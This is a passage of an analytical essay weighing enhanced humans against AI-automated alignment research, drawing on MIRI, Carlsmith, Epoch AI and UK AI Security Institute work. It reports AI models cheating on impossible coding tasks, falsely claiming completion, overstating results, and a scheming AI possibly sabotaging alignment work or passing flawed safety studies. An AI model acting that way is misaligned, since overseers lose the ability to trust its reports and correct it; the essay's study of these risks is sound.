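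MIRI supports augmentation but rejects this plan. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908. Such a horse might in principle outrun a car, but no one could have built it in time to compete with the Ford Model T, even with a twenty-year start. The page also argues against relying on brain implants, because screens already put information into people's heads efficiently. If scientists learned enough about how the brain stores knowledge to do better, AI developers might use the discovery before doctors could.

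MIRI's position is much stronger here. No method has given healthy adults a lasting gain in intelligence of even half a standard deviation, let alone a thousandfold increase. Once an AI system improves, its developer can run thousands of copies the same day, whereas surgeons would have to enhance people one at a time. The plan to have enhanced humans solve alignment requires much less enhancement, since they would only have to become smart enough to solve it once, during a pause in AI development.

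### Having AI do the alignment research

The main alternative to augmentation is to have AI do the alignment research, which wouldn't require surgery, a change in the law, or waiting for children to grow up. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares this plan with augmentation, which he calls "enhanced human labor", in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His target is AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building such an AI can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Once it existed, many copies could work day and night, fast enough to keep up with AI that was improving AI.

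Like MIRI, Carlsmith thinks enhanced humans might have human values by default, whereas an AI doing the research would be safe only if people had already partly succeeded at alignment. But the technology would take a long time to develop, and the people it produced would still work at human speed. Brain emulation is the only exception he knows of, because emulated people could run faster and in large numbers. He supports careful work on augmentation but thinks relying on it would be unwise, mainly because he doubts the world will manage a long enough pause.

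On this account, augmentation is essential only if AI as good as the best human experts still could not solve alignment. Carlsmith points out that anyone who believes this must explain why enhanced people would do better. MIRI argues that people smarter than Einstein would know when they were fooling themselves, but this is the least tested part of its argument.

MIRI also objects that AI able to do this research would already be dangerous. Carlsmith accepts that an AI secretly pursuing its own goals, which researchers call scheming, might sabotage its alignment work or hold back its best ideas. But he thinks the first AI systems capable of the work may not scheme, especially if they resemble current models and work on limited tasks. If they do scheme, researchers might be able to detect the scheming and train it away. Failing that, researchers could keep a scheming AI under tight control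 and use only the work they can check, though he says this should scare us.

### Why it matters whether people can check the work

Carlsmith expects some alignment research to be much easier to hand over to AI than the rest. Experiments on AI models can produce results that others can repeat, much as in biology or physics. Other questions are closer to philosophy, such as whether we can learn anything about a superintelligence from a test that today's models pass. People can settle these questions only by thinking about them, and they have a poor record of doing so.

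AI's results in 2026 fit this distinction fairly well. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI or follow its reasoning to know that the theorem is true. The same day, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts of AI mathematics, and it withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to *Retraction Watch* (October 2026). Mistakes in mathematics tend to be found quickly and do little harm. No program can check an alignment proposal this way, because nobody has stated mathematically what it would mean for a superintelligence to do what humanity intends.

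AI has done much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. One achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and the other 2 per cent, and both overstated their results.

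The Epoch test had a clear score, so the models failed because they didn't find a good enough idea, not because their work was hard to check. AI has been improving quickly, so that weakness may not last. Alignment researchers worry more about the exaggerated reports, because the score exposed them in Epoch's test and much of alignment research has no score.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain how this could end in disaster even if no AI were scheming. Companies train AI partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. When people can't tell good work from bad, this training removes only the mistakes they notice. The researchers cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to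 have completed such a task 29 per cent of the time. People can catch lies like these fairly easily today, but may not when an AI's task is to judge whether a new AI is safe.

They also warn that many correct studies can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose that an honest AI would pass any of ten safety studies, while a scheming one has an even chance of passing each. If researchers start out thinking the two kinds are equally likely, ten passes should reduce the chance that the AI is scheming to 0.1 per cent. But if there is also a one in ten chance that all the studies share a false assumption that would let a scheming AI pass every one, the chance that it is scheming is about 9 per cent. If the researchers were AIs copied from the same model, they would be especially likely to share such an assumption.

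The choice between the two plans therefore depends largely on whether people can reliably check alignment work. If they can, AI should be able to do most of it long before any enhanced child finishes school. Carlsmith hopes to start by using AI to do a vast number of experiments that people can check, including some that test ways of checking the more philosophical work. Bowkis and colleagues agree that researchers should look for such methods, but say that the leading candidates still have serious gaps. MIRI doubts that anyone can check whether an AI's proposal is safe.

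If people can't check an AI's work on alignment, it could lead them to disaster while they believed they were safe, which makes augmentation look better. But ordinary people couldn't check the work of someone with an IQ of 205 either. They would have to trust the enhanced researchers' motives and self-knowledge. Their motives would be easier to trust than an AI's, but nobody has been able to test their self-knowledge.

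### AI as a help to human judgement and to biology

AI might also help the people who make these decisions to think better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 72.7 per cent of experts expected AI to make Americans better at solving problems over the next 20 years, and 58.3 per cent expected it to make them better at difficult decisions. Among the public, only 36.9 per cent expected better decisions, and 39 per cent expected worse ones. The survey recorded opinions rather than measured effects. Someone can also make better decisions with a chatbot's help without becoming wiser.

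A chatbot could do part of what Yudkowsky wanted from an MRI scanner. It could read a researcher's draft and point out the sentences where she seemed to have started from the conclusion she wanted. It would cost almost nothing and respond in seconds. It could also be wrong, and a company that trained it to please its users would be training it to criticise their favourite ideas too gently.

One way round this is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. The person has to decide only the few points that settle the argument. Researchers are studying debate as a way to supervise AI that is smarter than the people judging it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate in its present form doesn't deal with pieces of evidence that share a hidden flaw. They suggest testing such methods on questions that experts can answer and the judges can't, which would show whether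 AI improves people's judgement.

AI may speed up biological research more than it improves anyone's judgement. MIRI thinks that AI designed for biotechnology could help with augmentation, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, AI could greatly shorten the laboratory work on eggs, sperm and gene editing, but the resulting children would still take just as long to grow up. Methods for enhancing adults would benefit more, though doctors would still have to wait to see how each treatment affected people.

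Waiting for better AI before starting would be a mistake if that AI were itself the danger. A system that could do ten years of biology in one year might also do ten years of AI research in that time. MIRI's proposed agreement is meant to separate these uses by halting work on more capable general AI while letting laboratories keep using existing models.
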